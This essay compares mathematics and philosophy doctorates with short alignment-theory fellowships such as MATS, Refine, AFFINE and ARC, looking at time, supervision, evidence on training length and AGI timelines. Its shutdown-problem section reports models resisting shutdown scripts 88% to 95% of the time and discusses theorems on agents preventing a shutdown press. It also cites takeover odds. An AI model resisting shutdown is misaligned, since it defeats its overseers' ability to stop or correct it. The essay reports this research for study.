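# What doctoral training in mathematics and philosophy has that the mentoring of alignment theorists lacks

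## What doctorates and alignment fellowships provide

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the research is experimental, meaning that researchers train or question a current model and measure what it does. Alignment theory uses proof, definition and argument to study the same problem where experiments on current models give little or no feedback. The branch that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning is called agent foundations.

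Alignment theory borrows its methods from mathematics and philosophy, where people learn to do research through a doctorate of about five years. Newcomers to alignment theory mostly learn in a fellowship, a funded programme that pairs them with mentors for weeks or months. Some fellows then receive a funded extension, usually of 6 to 12 months.

### Why a mentor cannot just run the experiment

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request, does not try to stop anyone from making the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent with a button that switches it off. The agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Five of Thornley's six assumptions are fairly standard, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by working backwards from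 later choices. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He derives that the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it is running to what it expects once it is off, and will reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

Checking Thornley's proof requires no laboratory, but its sixth assumption is a problem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) does not challenge the other five and asks what changes once a person has told the agent to stop. The order is evidence that something has gone wrong, so the agent may expect worse from staying on. And an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between obeying the order and evading it. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat what he has found on a walk but drops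 it on command. A defender of Thornley could answer that advanced agents may care very little about what people want, but that is a new premise and needs its own argument.

Suppose a student had written Thornley's paper and the mentor wanted to settle this by testing a model. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran something close to the obvious test, which Thorstad discusses in detail. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down.

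Thorstad thinks that a single task, in which carrying on did no harm, is little evidence of what agents would do on the brink of a catastrophe. That seems right, and the DeepMind result is just as weak a refutation of Thornley. His theorem concerns agents with stable preferences over whole futures, and it is far from clear that any of the thirteen models has such preferences.

Sometimes an experiment succeeds and the argument continues. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained small agents to collect coins on a grid while showing no preference between a short run and a long one. The agents scored close to the maximum on both of the team's measures, Neutrality and Usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent makes every possible run length equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.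 So an agent that could have a short run or a long one gets full marks for choosing between them at random, however many extra coins the long run offers. Thorstad counts this as a serious loss of performance, and Cullen and colleagues note that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The agents' scores can't settle whether the team defined the right quantity, because that is a question about formalisation, the turning of an informal question into a precise mathematical one.

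Some theorists see even less room for experiments. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that he found it hard to think how an experiment would bear on his work, since powerful agents do not exist yet and present models do not display what he is trying to understand. An anonymous commenter replied that humans and cheap, somewhat agentic models do exist, and that a theory of agency that applies to neither deserves suspicion. This is a fair demand to make of a theory, but it is less help to a mentor, because such a test might discredit a research programme after some years but would rarely show a student within a month that a definition was wrong.

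### The two doctorates

An American doctorate in mathematics starts with courses and examinations. Wesleyan University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Mathematics* requires students to sit general examinations in algebra, analysis and topology in the summer after their first year, and to pass an oral examination on a more specialised subject by the end of their third. Carnegie Mellon University permits two attempts at its qualifying oral and does not normally keep a student who fails both. Students at Vanderbilt University choose a research adviser by the end of the second year, while those at Carnegie Mellon choose one after passing the oral. Tulane University's *Ph.D. Program Requirements* sets aside the fourth and fifth years for the dissertation and its defence. A Wesleyan thesis must make a substantial original contribution and meet the standard of current research journals, so that standard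 affects a student's work before it is submitted to a journal. Students usually submit papers from the thesis to such journals, and in the final year they apply for jobs, often temporary postdoctoral posts.

Philosophy departments also begin with courses, but they examine students more through essays. At the University of Oregon, each of the two comprehensive examinations is an extended research project, one of them in the history of philosophy. The department promises five years of funding, and most students finish in five to six. The University of Notre Dame (2025) reviews its students in the second year and has them name an adviser and an oral committee at the start of the fifth semester. The University of Pittsburgh's *Distribution/Course Work Requirements* requires 24 courses, then a meeting at which a committee approves or rejects the dissertation plan, then a dissertation of at most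 250 pages and a final oral. One committee member must come from outside the department. Some departments also give students practice in publishing. At The New School, two faculty members must certify each of two papers as publishable in form, and under Fordham University's *Ph.D. in Philosophy*, two readers review a qualifying paper blind, much as journal referees would. The job search comes at the end here too, and candidates typically submit part of the thesis as a writing sample.

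In both disciplines, students work on the thesis for roughly the second half of the five years. They spend the first half on background that many alignment fellows already have, which matters when comparing a five-year doctorate with a ten-week fellowship.

### A theory fellowship in 2026

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. By August 2026, it counted over 630 researchers who had come through its programmes. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. By its own count, that year's summer cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The autumn programme lasts 10 weeks, and the one starting in January 2027 lasts 12. MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel.

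Applicants first choose among seven tracks, one of which is theory, and then apply to streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this to applying to doctoral supervisors. Each fellow gets at least an hour a week with the mentor, so the main programme guarantees only 10 to 12 hours, though many mentors give more. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with planning and with stalled projects.

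MATS says its theory track aims at "durable conceptual progress" and mainly uses reasoning and proof. Fellows in the agent foundations stream study when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Their mentor offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting every week, and aims to settle the topic by week two. He rates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, since a pure philosopher may struggle to evaluate proofs and a pure mathematician may struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, work in its Berkeley office, and it is not uncommon for them to spend two or three hours a week with their mentor.

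The track covers more than alignment theory in the strict sense. One stream studies AI welfare, and another combines experiments on real models with theorems about AI systems that prove their own outputs correct. A designer who wants to know how fellows manage without experimental feedback should look at particular streams, because looking at the whole track will make them seem to manage better than they do.

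Every fellow completes two milestones: a research plan or project proposal, due around the middle of the programme, and a poster at a closing symposium. Theory fellows also produce a paper, technical report, conceptual write-up or formal result, which MATS expects many of them to keep refining after the programme. Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones.

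How many fellows get one? MATS has published three figures, and they count different things:

- About 75% of all fellows continue into the extension, according to MATS's guide for summer 2026 applicants.
- Roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension receive one, according to MATS's page on the autumn 2026 programme.
- Over 80% of all fellows receive one, according to MATS's announcement of the autumn cohort.

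The first two figures are consistent if about 94% of fellows apply and everyone who succeeds takes up the offer. The last figure is hard to reconcile with an 80% success rate unless nearly everybody applies or the figures come from different cohorts. Three quarters is the safest number to plan with. MATS also estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme, as expected if three quarters of them stayed for six months after the first 12 weeks. None of the figures separates theory fellows from the rest.

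Other forms of training include a 10-week fellowship that Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, ran in 2026 for roughly four to six people doing purely mathematical work. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* advertised a month-long residential seminar near Prague for that spring. Research centres such as Constellation host visiting fellows. Incubators help people start a new research agenda or organisation, and MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes one such track within a new Residency of 6 to 24 months. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* justifies the Residency's length by the need for work on foundational challenges that "take years, not weeks", but the Residency is for people with a track record.

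### Five conditions

A doctorate gives students supports that a fellowship may lack. Five of them look like plausible reasons why slow apprenticeship works, and each has a claimed effect on the student.

1. Time. A student with about five years can learn the background, fail at a problem or two, and still finish something.
2. Problems. The field hands down questions that its members already think worth answering, some of them small enough for a beginner. The student need not invent a good question before learning how to answer one.
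3. Agreement on correctness. When a supervisor calls an argument broken, other experts would call it broken too, and the student gradually learns to find the break alone.
4. Referees. An expert other than the author or the supervisor judges the paper for a journal or conference, which catches mistakes that the two of them share.
5. Jobs. Employers reward good research, so it is rational for a student to spend years on work that pays off late.

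Not every doctorate has everything on this list. Philosophers agree on few results and have disagreed about many central questions for generations, yet philosophy departments train capable researchers. Agreement on correctness may matter less than it seems, or a narrower kind may be enough, such as agreement on whether a conclusion follows and which premise matters most. The dispute over the shutdown theorem already has this narrower kind of agreement. Thorstad accepts that Thornley's conclusion follows from his assumptions, and can name the assumption he would give up.

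It is also doubtful that doctorates provide jobs, since academic posts are scarce in both mathematics and philosophy and many people who complete the training never get one. If the training works regardless, that may be because students hope for a job, or because they would have done the research anyway.

Fellowships also have some of the five, at least in part. MATS has milestones reviewed double-blind, which is a modest form of refereeing, even if its purpose is to allot extensions. Dovetail gives its applicants one-page write-ups of problems to choose from. A MATS fellow who wins the longest extension has about 15 months in all, nearly all of it for research, compared with the two years or so that Tulane's timetable leaves for a dissertation. A fellow who gets no extension has much less time. Dovetail estimates that newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see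 how its concepts bear on the research problems, which leaves four weeks in a 10-week programme.

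## Deciding how long training should last

A designer who thinks four weeks of research is too short has to decide how long would be enough. The obvious benchmark is the doctorate, which usually takes longer than the five years that departments plan for. The *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, a yearly census by the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), covers everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American institution. Mathematicians who graduated in 2024 took a median of 5.8 years from the start of their doctoral programme and 6.0 from the start of graduate school, according to NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex*. NCSES's *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* combines philosophy with religious studies, and gives medians of 7.0 years from the start of the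 doctoral programme and 9.8 from the start of graduate school. Part of that 9.8 years was probably spent on a separate master's degree, or away from university after it. About 85% of graduates in philosophy and religious studies had a master's, compared with 64% in mathematics.

The doctorate has hardly got shorter in fifty years. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives a median of 6.3 years from the start of graduate school for mathematicians and statisticians in 1974, 7.2 in 1994 and 6.1 in 2024, although email, typesetting software and searchable archives all arrived in between. No broad field had a 2024 median below five years from the start of the doctoral programme. Students may use all the years that their funding covers, and supervisors may expect more of a thesis as the tools improve. The medians therefore don't establish how quickly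 a researcher can be trained, and anyone designing a training programme also needs to look at what students do during those years.

### What fills the years

Learning the background is the easiest part of training to shorten, because a programme can admit people who already have it. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, which describes the centre's stream for fellows, lists the expected level of mathematics as that of a strong undergraduate at a leading university. Most fellows would still have to learn the background in alignment, including what people have tried and why it failed, because few applicants will have learned that from courses.

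It is much harder to schedule time for failed attempts. Suppose a student wants to prove that every agent meeting some definition of goal-directedness must keep a model of its surroundings. She spends six weeks on a proof that keeps failing at the same step, and three more finding a counterexample. She then needs another month to work out whether the counterexample refutes the idea or only shows that her definition was too loose. The 13 weeks are good training, because she has learned something about definitions that she would not have understood in week one. In a 12-week fellowship, she would have to make her poster before she knew what she had found. Experienced researchers have this problem too. MATS warns applicants that researchers at the Alignment Research Center spend much of their time searching for the right formalisation.

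A student who fails also needs enough time to start again. Someone who gives up a problem after three years of a five-year doctorate has two years left, whereas a fellow who gives one up in week six of twelve, about when a research plan is due, has only six weeks. Small problems help because a fellow can finish or abandon one and go on to the next. According to MATS, most fellows at the Alignment Research Center work on several projects during their stay. But a programme with only small problems gives students no practice at staying with a large one.

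It also takes time to see whether a student has learned from correction. Suppose a supervisor notices that a lemma in a draft assumes what the student was meant to prove, and the student repairs it. Some months later he makes the same mistake in a different proof, but catches it before anyone else reads it. Catching it himself is the evidence that he has learned something, and a short programme may end before that happens.

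### The arithmetic

A 12-week fellowship lasts 4.6% as long as a five-year doctorate. With an extension of 6 to 12 months, a fellow trains for about 9 to 15 months, or 15% to 25% of the five years. The median doctorate takes longer than five years in both fields, so 15 months is 22% of the median in mathematics and 18% in philosophy and religious studies.

We can count supervision in a similar way, assuming that every student and fellow gets one hour a week. We also assume that a doctorate includes four years of research, each with 40 working weeks, that fellows work every week, and that their mentors keep up the weekly hour during an extension.

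| Training | Approximate length | Share of five years | Hours of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 5 years | 100% | 160 |
| Fellowship only | 12 weeks | 4.6% | 12 |
| Fellowship and 6-month extension | 9 months | 15% | 38 |
| Fellowship and 12-month extension | 15 months | 25% | 64 |

Four research years is a generous assumption, because courses and examinations take time. If only the last two years count, the doctoral student gets 80 hours, not much more than the 64 hours a fellow gets with the longest extension. A fellow without an extension gets 12. The extension therefore matters far more than whether the main programme lasts 10 weeks or 12.

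A programme could partly make up the difference with more meetings. A fellow who sees a mentor for three hours a week over 10 weeks gets 30 hours, as many as the doctoral student in this example gets in 30 weeks. But the doctoral student has a week to do something new before each meeting, while a fellow who meets the mentor three times in a week will mostly be discussing the same work. The extra meetings help when a fellow is stuck on something the mentor can explain, but much less when the fellow needs time to try it alone.

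### Three months to invent an agenda

Refine was an incubator for alignment researchers that Conjecture, a company with offices in London, hosted from August to October 2022. Conjecture had the unusually ambitious aim of getting each researcher to develop a radically different agenda of their own.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) set out a plan in which participants would spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks they would propose ideas, discuss each one's assumptions and limits with the organiser, and then either develop the idea or write it up and drop it. This is a sensible way to find out sooner that an idea fails if discussion can expose the flaw, but it helps less when the flaw appears only after two months of trying to prove something.

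Refine's organiser chose to be its only regular mentor. He thought that newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's view of the problem and then struggle to abandon it. He called the MATS approach an accelerated doctorate for existing agendas. Refine would instead have a generalist mentor who could see the value and the faults in almost any approach.

A few weeks after the programme ended, the organiser scored it 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing work. One was still building an agenda, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. The five had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Several established researchers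 said the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though others were critical.

The organiser blamed recruitment rather than the programme's three-month length. He had advertised mostly to effective altruists and to the rationalist community, an online movement interested in better reasoning, and so had drawn a rather uniform group. He also thought that he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with working alone, and that the programme should have started with explicit exercises, an overview of current research and a determined effort to find flaws in existing models of alignment.

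More time might have helped the participant who was still building an agenda and the one who felt unready. It would not have brought in a linguist or a sociologist, whom the organiser said his advertising was never going to reach. The effect of having no one-to-one mentors is harder to assess. One commenter saw this as a basic difference from MATS, which matched each participant with a mentor. If the organiser was right about how mentors influence newcomers, specialist mentors would have made the work better but less original, and he was scoring originality. But a good supervisor can also help a student take an odd idea much further than the student could alone.

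Refine had five participants, no comparison group and several faults at once, so nobody can say how much its length contributed to its producing no radically different research agendas. The results were also counted too early to include an agenda that took two years to form. Linda Linsefors, one of the five, was a mentor at AFFINE's seminar in 2026, but some of the group worked in alignment before Refine, so it is unclear how much credit the programme deserves. The target was also very high, since most new doctors of mathematics or philosophy have not founded a radically different research agenda either, and their departments do not count them as failures.

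### A month with nothing to hand in

AFFINE's organisers argue that in a field without settled concepts, people can only produce something presentable within a few months if they accept someone else's framing of the problem before examining it. So they gave the thirty participants at their first seminar a month together and did not require them to produce anything.

The organisers also thought that there were too few good mentors, and that following one discourages the independence they wanted. They still listed 19 mentors, some of whom came for only part of the month, but participants learned mostly from each other. An app collected reading material and let people mark publicly which topics they could explain. Anyone who wanted to learn about quantilizers (AI designs that deliberately avoid optimising as hard as they can), for example, could find someone to explain them and book a session.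 The person explaining benefits too, because teaching a concept often means finding a new way to put it.

This covers background quickly and takes few resources. It is less clear that it can correct mistakes, since two beginners who share a misunderstanding may just confirm it for each other. The organisers also seem to want more mentoring, as they plan to assign each participant a mentor at future seminars.

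At first, participants did not believe that nobody would judge them on output, and they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and do that. The organisers say they eventually overcame this by telling people directly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything on which they could make significant headway in a month. Any programme that promises freedom from deadlines should expect the same suspicion, particularly if its participants will soon apply for jobs or grants.

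Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers most wanted participants to think freely without worrying about results. They say they cannot measure this but believe they achieved it, and they cite the number of whiteboards people filled.

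These ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and made useful contacts, but poor evidence about research, and a rating of long-term productivity so soon afterwards is a forecast. AFFINE's month was also shorter than the programmes its organisers criticise, so it tested the effect of removing required output but not of giving people more time. The organisers now plan a fellowship for longer work, which would come closer to testing their argument.

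### Ten weeks as a trial

A short stay makes more sense when its main purpose is to find out whether the visitor and the organization should keep working together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes visiting researchers throughout the year, typically for 10 weeks, though it can be flexible about the length. Most of ARC's team joined this way. People can also apply directly for permanent positions, but the requirements are significantly higher.

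ARC describes the visit as a way to assess fit for a full-time role and expects to invite a third to a half of visitors to stay. In an older notice, ARC put the share at around half. Both figures are expectations, not records of how many visitors were invited. The visit gives both sides ten weeks to decide, and visitors who stay may then have years to learn.

Many visitors are also well into their training when they arrive. *Theory and AI Alignment*, a post by Aaronson, includes a notice from the centre seeking people with strong mathematics, especially graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Someone in the fourth year of a doctorate has probably failed at a problem already, and has certainly had work corrected. For that person, ten weeks adds to experience that a beginner would lack.

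The training may still be too short for finding a research direction. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who has worked on quantum computing for about 25 years. He writes that after a few years of part-time work on alignment, he has no systematic answer to what theorists like him can contribute, only a collection of problems where their methods might help. His own group at the University of Texas at Austin recruits doctoral students and offers two-year postdoctoral fellowships. If someone with Aaronson's experience needs years to get oriented, a newcomer who feels lost in week ten may still be capable of the work.

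Programmes can also choose an aim that fits a short stay. PIBBSS, a group that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, advertised a six-week residency for mathematicians in early 2026. Its projects were meant to start lines of research in mathematical alignment, under mentors who already knew both fields. Six weeks is a reasonable length for starting research, provided that the mathematician has somewhere to continue it.

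### Does longer training make better researchers?

No study seems to compare theorists after three months of training with theorists after a year or more. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, and much of it concerns undergraduates.

*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for Ph.D. students* (2017) reports the most discouraging result for short courses. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American institutions, some of whom had attended boot camps or bridge programmes lasting from a few days to several weeks. They found no evidence of a benefit across 115 variables covering skills, publications and how well students had settled into the academic community. Earlier studies had judged such courses effective because participants liked them and thought them valuable, and AFFINE has the same kind of evidence.

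*When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017) reported that the result puzzled people who teach short courses. The result is a limited guide to fellowships because all the students in the study were also doing a doctorate, and several years of other training may have masked whatever a boot camp added. A fellow in alignment theory may have no doctorate to go back to. A two-day workshop can also succeed in teaching one piece of software without affecting anybody's publications. The study does, however, undermine the use of satisfaction as a proxy for research ability.

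Vu, Arruda and colleagues (2026) address length more directly by comparing a one-year and a two-year undergraduate research programme that ran side by side at California State University, Long Beach. Both paid students to do research with a faculty mentor and offered similar classes and support. Among 117 students, those in the two-year programme rated their research skills higher at the end and had more publications and professional presentations. The groups did not differ in final grades, number of awards or how many went on to graduate school.

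The university did not assign students at random. It had designed the one-year programme for advanced students who joined late, and they were more likely to have transferred from another institution, although the researchers adjusted for this. The difference in publications is also hard to interpret, because one group had an extra year to publish and, as Vu and colleagues acknowledge, students who stay longer receive more training in total. So the study supports the modest conclusion that a second year produces more finished work, while one good year may be enough to get a student to the next stage.

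Earlier research on a two-year programme found that students' ratings of their own skill in data analysis and statistics peaked after the first summer, fell by the end of the first year and then rose again. Their ratings of their writing improved steadily. Vu and colleagues, who review this research, suggest that the early peak may have been overconfidence. If so, a survey at the end of a 10-week fellowship would reach people when they overrate their analytical skills.

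Another study in the review used a better measure than students' opinions of themselves. Researchers scored first-year graduate students' research proposals against fixed criteria, and students with more semesters of undergraduate research tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, since the keenest students may simply do more research. A seminar like AFFINE's could use this method without requiring participants to produce research. It could give them an unfamiliar alignment proposal to criticise at the start and another at the end, and have experts score the criticisms without knowing which came first.

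MATS is better placed than most to learn what extra months do, because it already reviews applications for extensions. It could follow the fellows who only just got an extension and those who only just missed one, and have outsiders judge their work three years later. The two groups should be similar when the decision is made, so a later difference would be some evidence of the effect of the extra time and the support that came with it. But if 80% of applicants succeed, a cohort of 120 produces at most 24 refusals, and few of those would be theorists. MATS would have to pool several years of cohorts, and even then it might detect only a large effect.

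### Signs that a programme is too short

Until somebody does that, a designer has to rely on what happens inside the programme. Some of the warning signs appear within a single cohort.

- Fellows choose problems because they fit the calendar. Ask each of them in week two what they would work on if they had a year. A few different answers are normal. If most people name something else, and their mentors agree that it would be the better problem, the programme is too short for the research it claims to support.
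- Nobody changes problem after the halfway point. Beginners pick badly and so do experts, so some projects ought to die late. If none do, fellows have probably worked out that they can't afford to start again.
- Mentors repair the proofs themselves. This is natural with a poster due on Friday, and it gives the fellow a better poster. It also means that the fellow has watched a repair and not made one.
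- The first full draft reaches the mentor in the last two weeks. Whatever the number of meetings before that, the fellow gets one round of correction on a complete argument.
- Every closing presentation reports a success. In theory, a definition that turned out to be useless is a common and respectable result, and its absence suggests that people chose safe questions or stopped looking before they found the flaw.
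- Fellows need an extension to finish what they started. About three quarters of MATS fellows continue, which could mean that their projects are going well or that 10 to 12 weeks was never enough. The people to ask are the quarter who leave.

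## Weighing long training against a short deadline

The obvious remedy for a programme that is too short for its research is to lengthen it, and a doctorate offers more time than any fellowship. But many people who want to work on AI safety say they don't have five years, because they expect AI to advance so quickly that anyone who enrols now will graduate too late to help.

### The argument from urgency

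*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, warns that a doctorate takes three to seven years, which is a long time if powerful AI may be near. Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. AI will reach some decisive level of capability within a few years.
2. Human work on alignment after that date is worth little, because the outcome no longer depends on it or because AI systems do the work.
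3. A doctoral student produces little of use before graduating.
4. A newcomer who skips the doctorate can do useful work much sooner.

People mostly debate when the deadline will come, but the case for skipping a doctorate also fails if late work still counts, if doctoral students do useful work, or if newcomers without a doctorate achieve little. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* supports the quicker route by pointing out that the people who lead research at Google and Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have no graduate degrees. But interpretability experiments give quick feedback, and an engineer can move into the field gradually, so these careers are weak evidence about people who want to prove theorems.

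### The case for enrolling anyway

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in a post that mainly gives Gleave's opinion, argue that the field is especially short of research leads, who come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and decide how to respond to the results. Gleave thinks these skills typically take about five years to learn. An assistant who carries out other people's ideas gets little practice at them, and an independent researcher usually has no mentor. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see immediately whether it is promising, so a student who brings an idea to every weekly meeting learns much faster than someone working alone. Gleave adds that lacking a mentor is a much bigger disadvantage where experiments give little feedback. His argument is therefore stronger for theorists than for the experimental researchers he mostly discusses.

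He concedes that a doctorate looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years. If it takes ten, he says, a graduate would still have about five years to use the training. A commenter objected that AI expected within ten years could also arrive next year. Another answered that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. A doctorate that tripled the quality of someone's research could be worth getting even if it halved the time they had left to do research.

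In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, warned against treating the median of a timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability) as a fixed date. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They also gave a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, six years after he wrote, and a 9% chance that it had already come. Excluding that 9%, the chance that AGI would come after January 2029 was 41/91, or 45%, so someone who delayed a career by six years would keep 45% of its expected value even if work after AGI counted for nothing. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person slightly more than twice as effective.

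January 2029 is about two years away, so the 45% is out of date. A student who enrols in 2027 can still use the method by estimating how likely it is that human research will still matter after 2032.

Lawsen also denied that doctoral students produce nothing. He thought a doctorate was closer to an entry-level research job, at least once the courses are over. One of his examples was a paper that Collin Burns wrote in his second year. His argument applies only to students whose thesis is about alignment. A commenter on Gleave's post, who has a doctorate in a field close to AI, said that anyone else spends most of five years on work that is only loosely relevant. This includes students writing a conventional thesis in pure mathematics.

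### Forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its forecasts quickly this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), were only slightly earlier.

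In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means a system that an AI company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

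Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. But the estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

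Other forecasters give quite different dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave his odds to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, and Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo for Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports the estimate by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the definitions used by several groups, including the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

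| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
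| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

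The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before METR's report, and the 2050 median in the institute's own June account is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Todd (2026) gives a reason to distrust late dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* checked forecasts from the previous 18 months and found most of them too slow. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and the score was 94% by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The panel's definition of AGI includes cost and covers most office work, so its members could have greatly underestimated progress in mathematics and still be roughly right about when AGI will arrive.

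Even people alarmed by the new evidence disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or has no fallback should AI take longer. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to slow down, which would give people with long training more time to use it.

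### A worked example

People designing training programs can't wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd suggests that newcomers write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make a plan for each date, and estimate how much good each plan would do. They would then multiply each estimate by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result.

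A simpler version compares two plans, using invented numbers. A fellow trains for one year and then produces 1 unit of useful research a year. A doctoral student produces 0.3 units a year for five years and 2 a year afterwards. Research done after the deadline doesn't count. If the deadline is *T* years away and *T* is at least 5, the fellow produces *T* − 1 units and the doctoral student produces 1.5 + 2(*T* − 5). The totals are equal when *T* is 7.5. If the student produces 0.6 units a year during the doctorate, the totals are equal when *T* is 6.

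| Deadline | Fellow | Doctoral student, 0.3 a year while training | Doctoral student, 0.6 a year while training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 years | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 7.5 years | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 10 years | 9 | 11.5 | 13 |
| 20 years | 19 | 31.5 | 33 |

If the deadline is equally likely to be 3 or 20 years away, the fellow's expected output is (2 + 19)/2 = 10.5 units and the slower doctoral student's is (0.9 + 31.5)/2 = 16.2. The doctoral student's is higher because they produce 12.5 more units than the fellow in the long case and only 1.1 fewer in the short case. For the fellow to have the higher expected value, work in the short case would have to count more than 12.5/1.1, or about 11, times as much as work in the long case, or, if work counts equally in both, the chance of the three-year deadline would have to be above 92%.

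### What the result depends on

Most of the doctorate's lead comes from work in the second decade. Suppose that in the long case AI takes over all useful alignment research after ten years. The doctoral student then leads by only 2.5 units, and work in the short case needs to count just 2.3 times as much as work in the long case for the fellow to win. If AI takes over after 7.5 years, the lead disappears. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution during the intelligence explosion. If they do, only the research people finish before then counts, so the deadline in the example should be the date when human research stops adding anything. That date could come well before AI has replaced most office workers.

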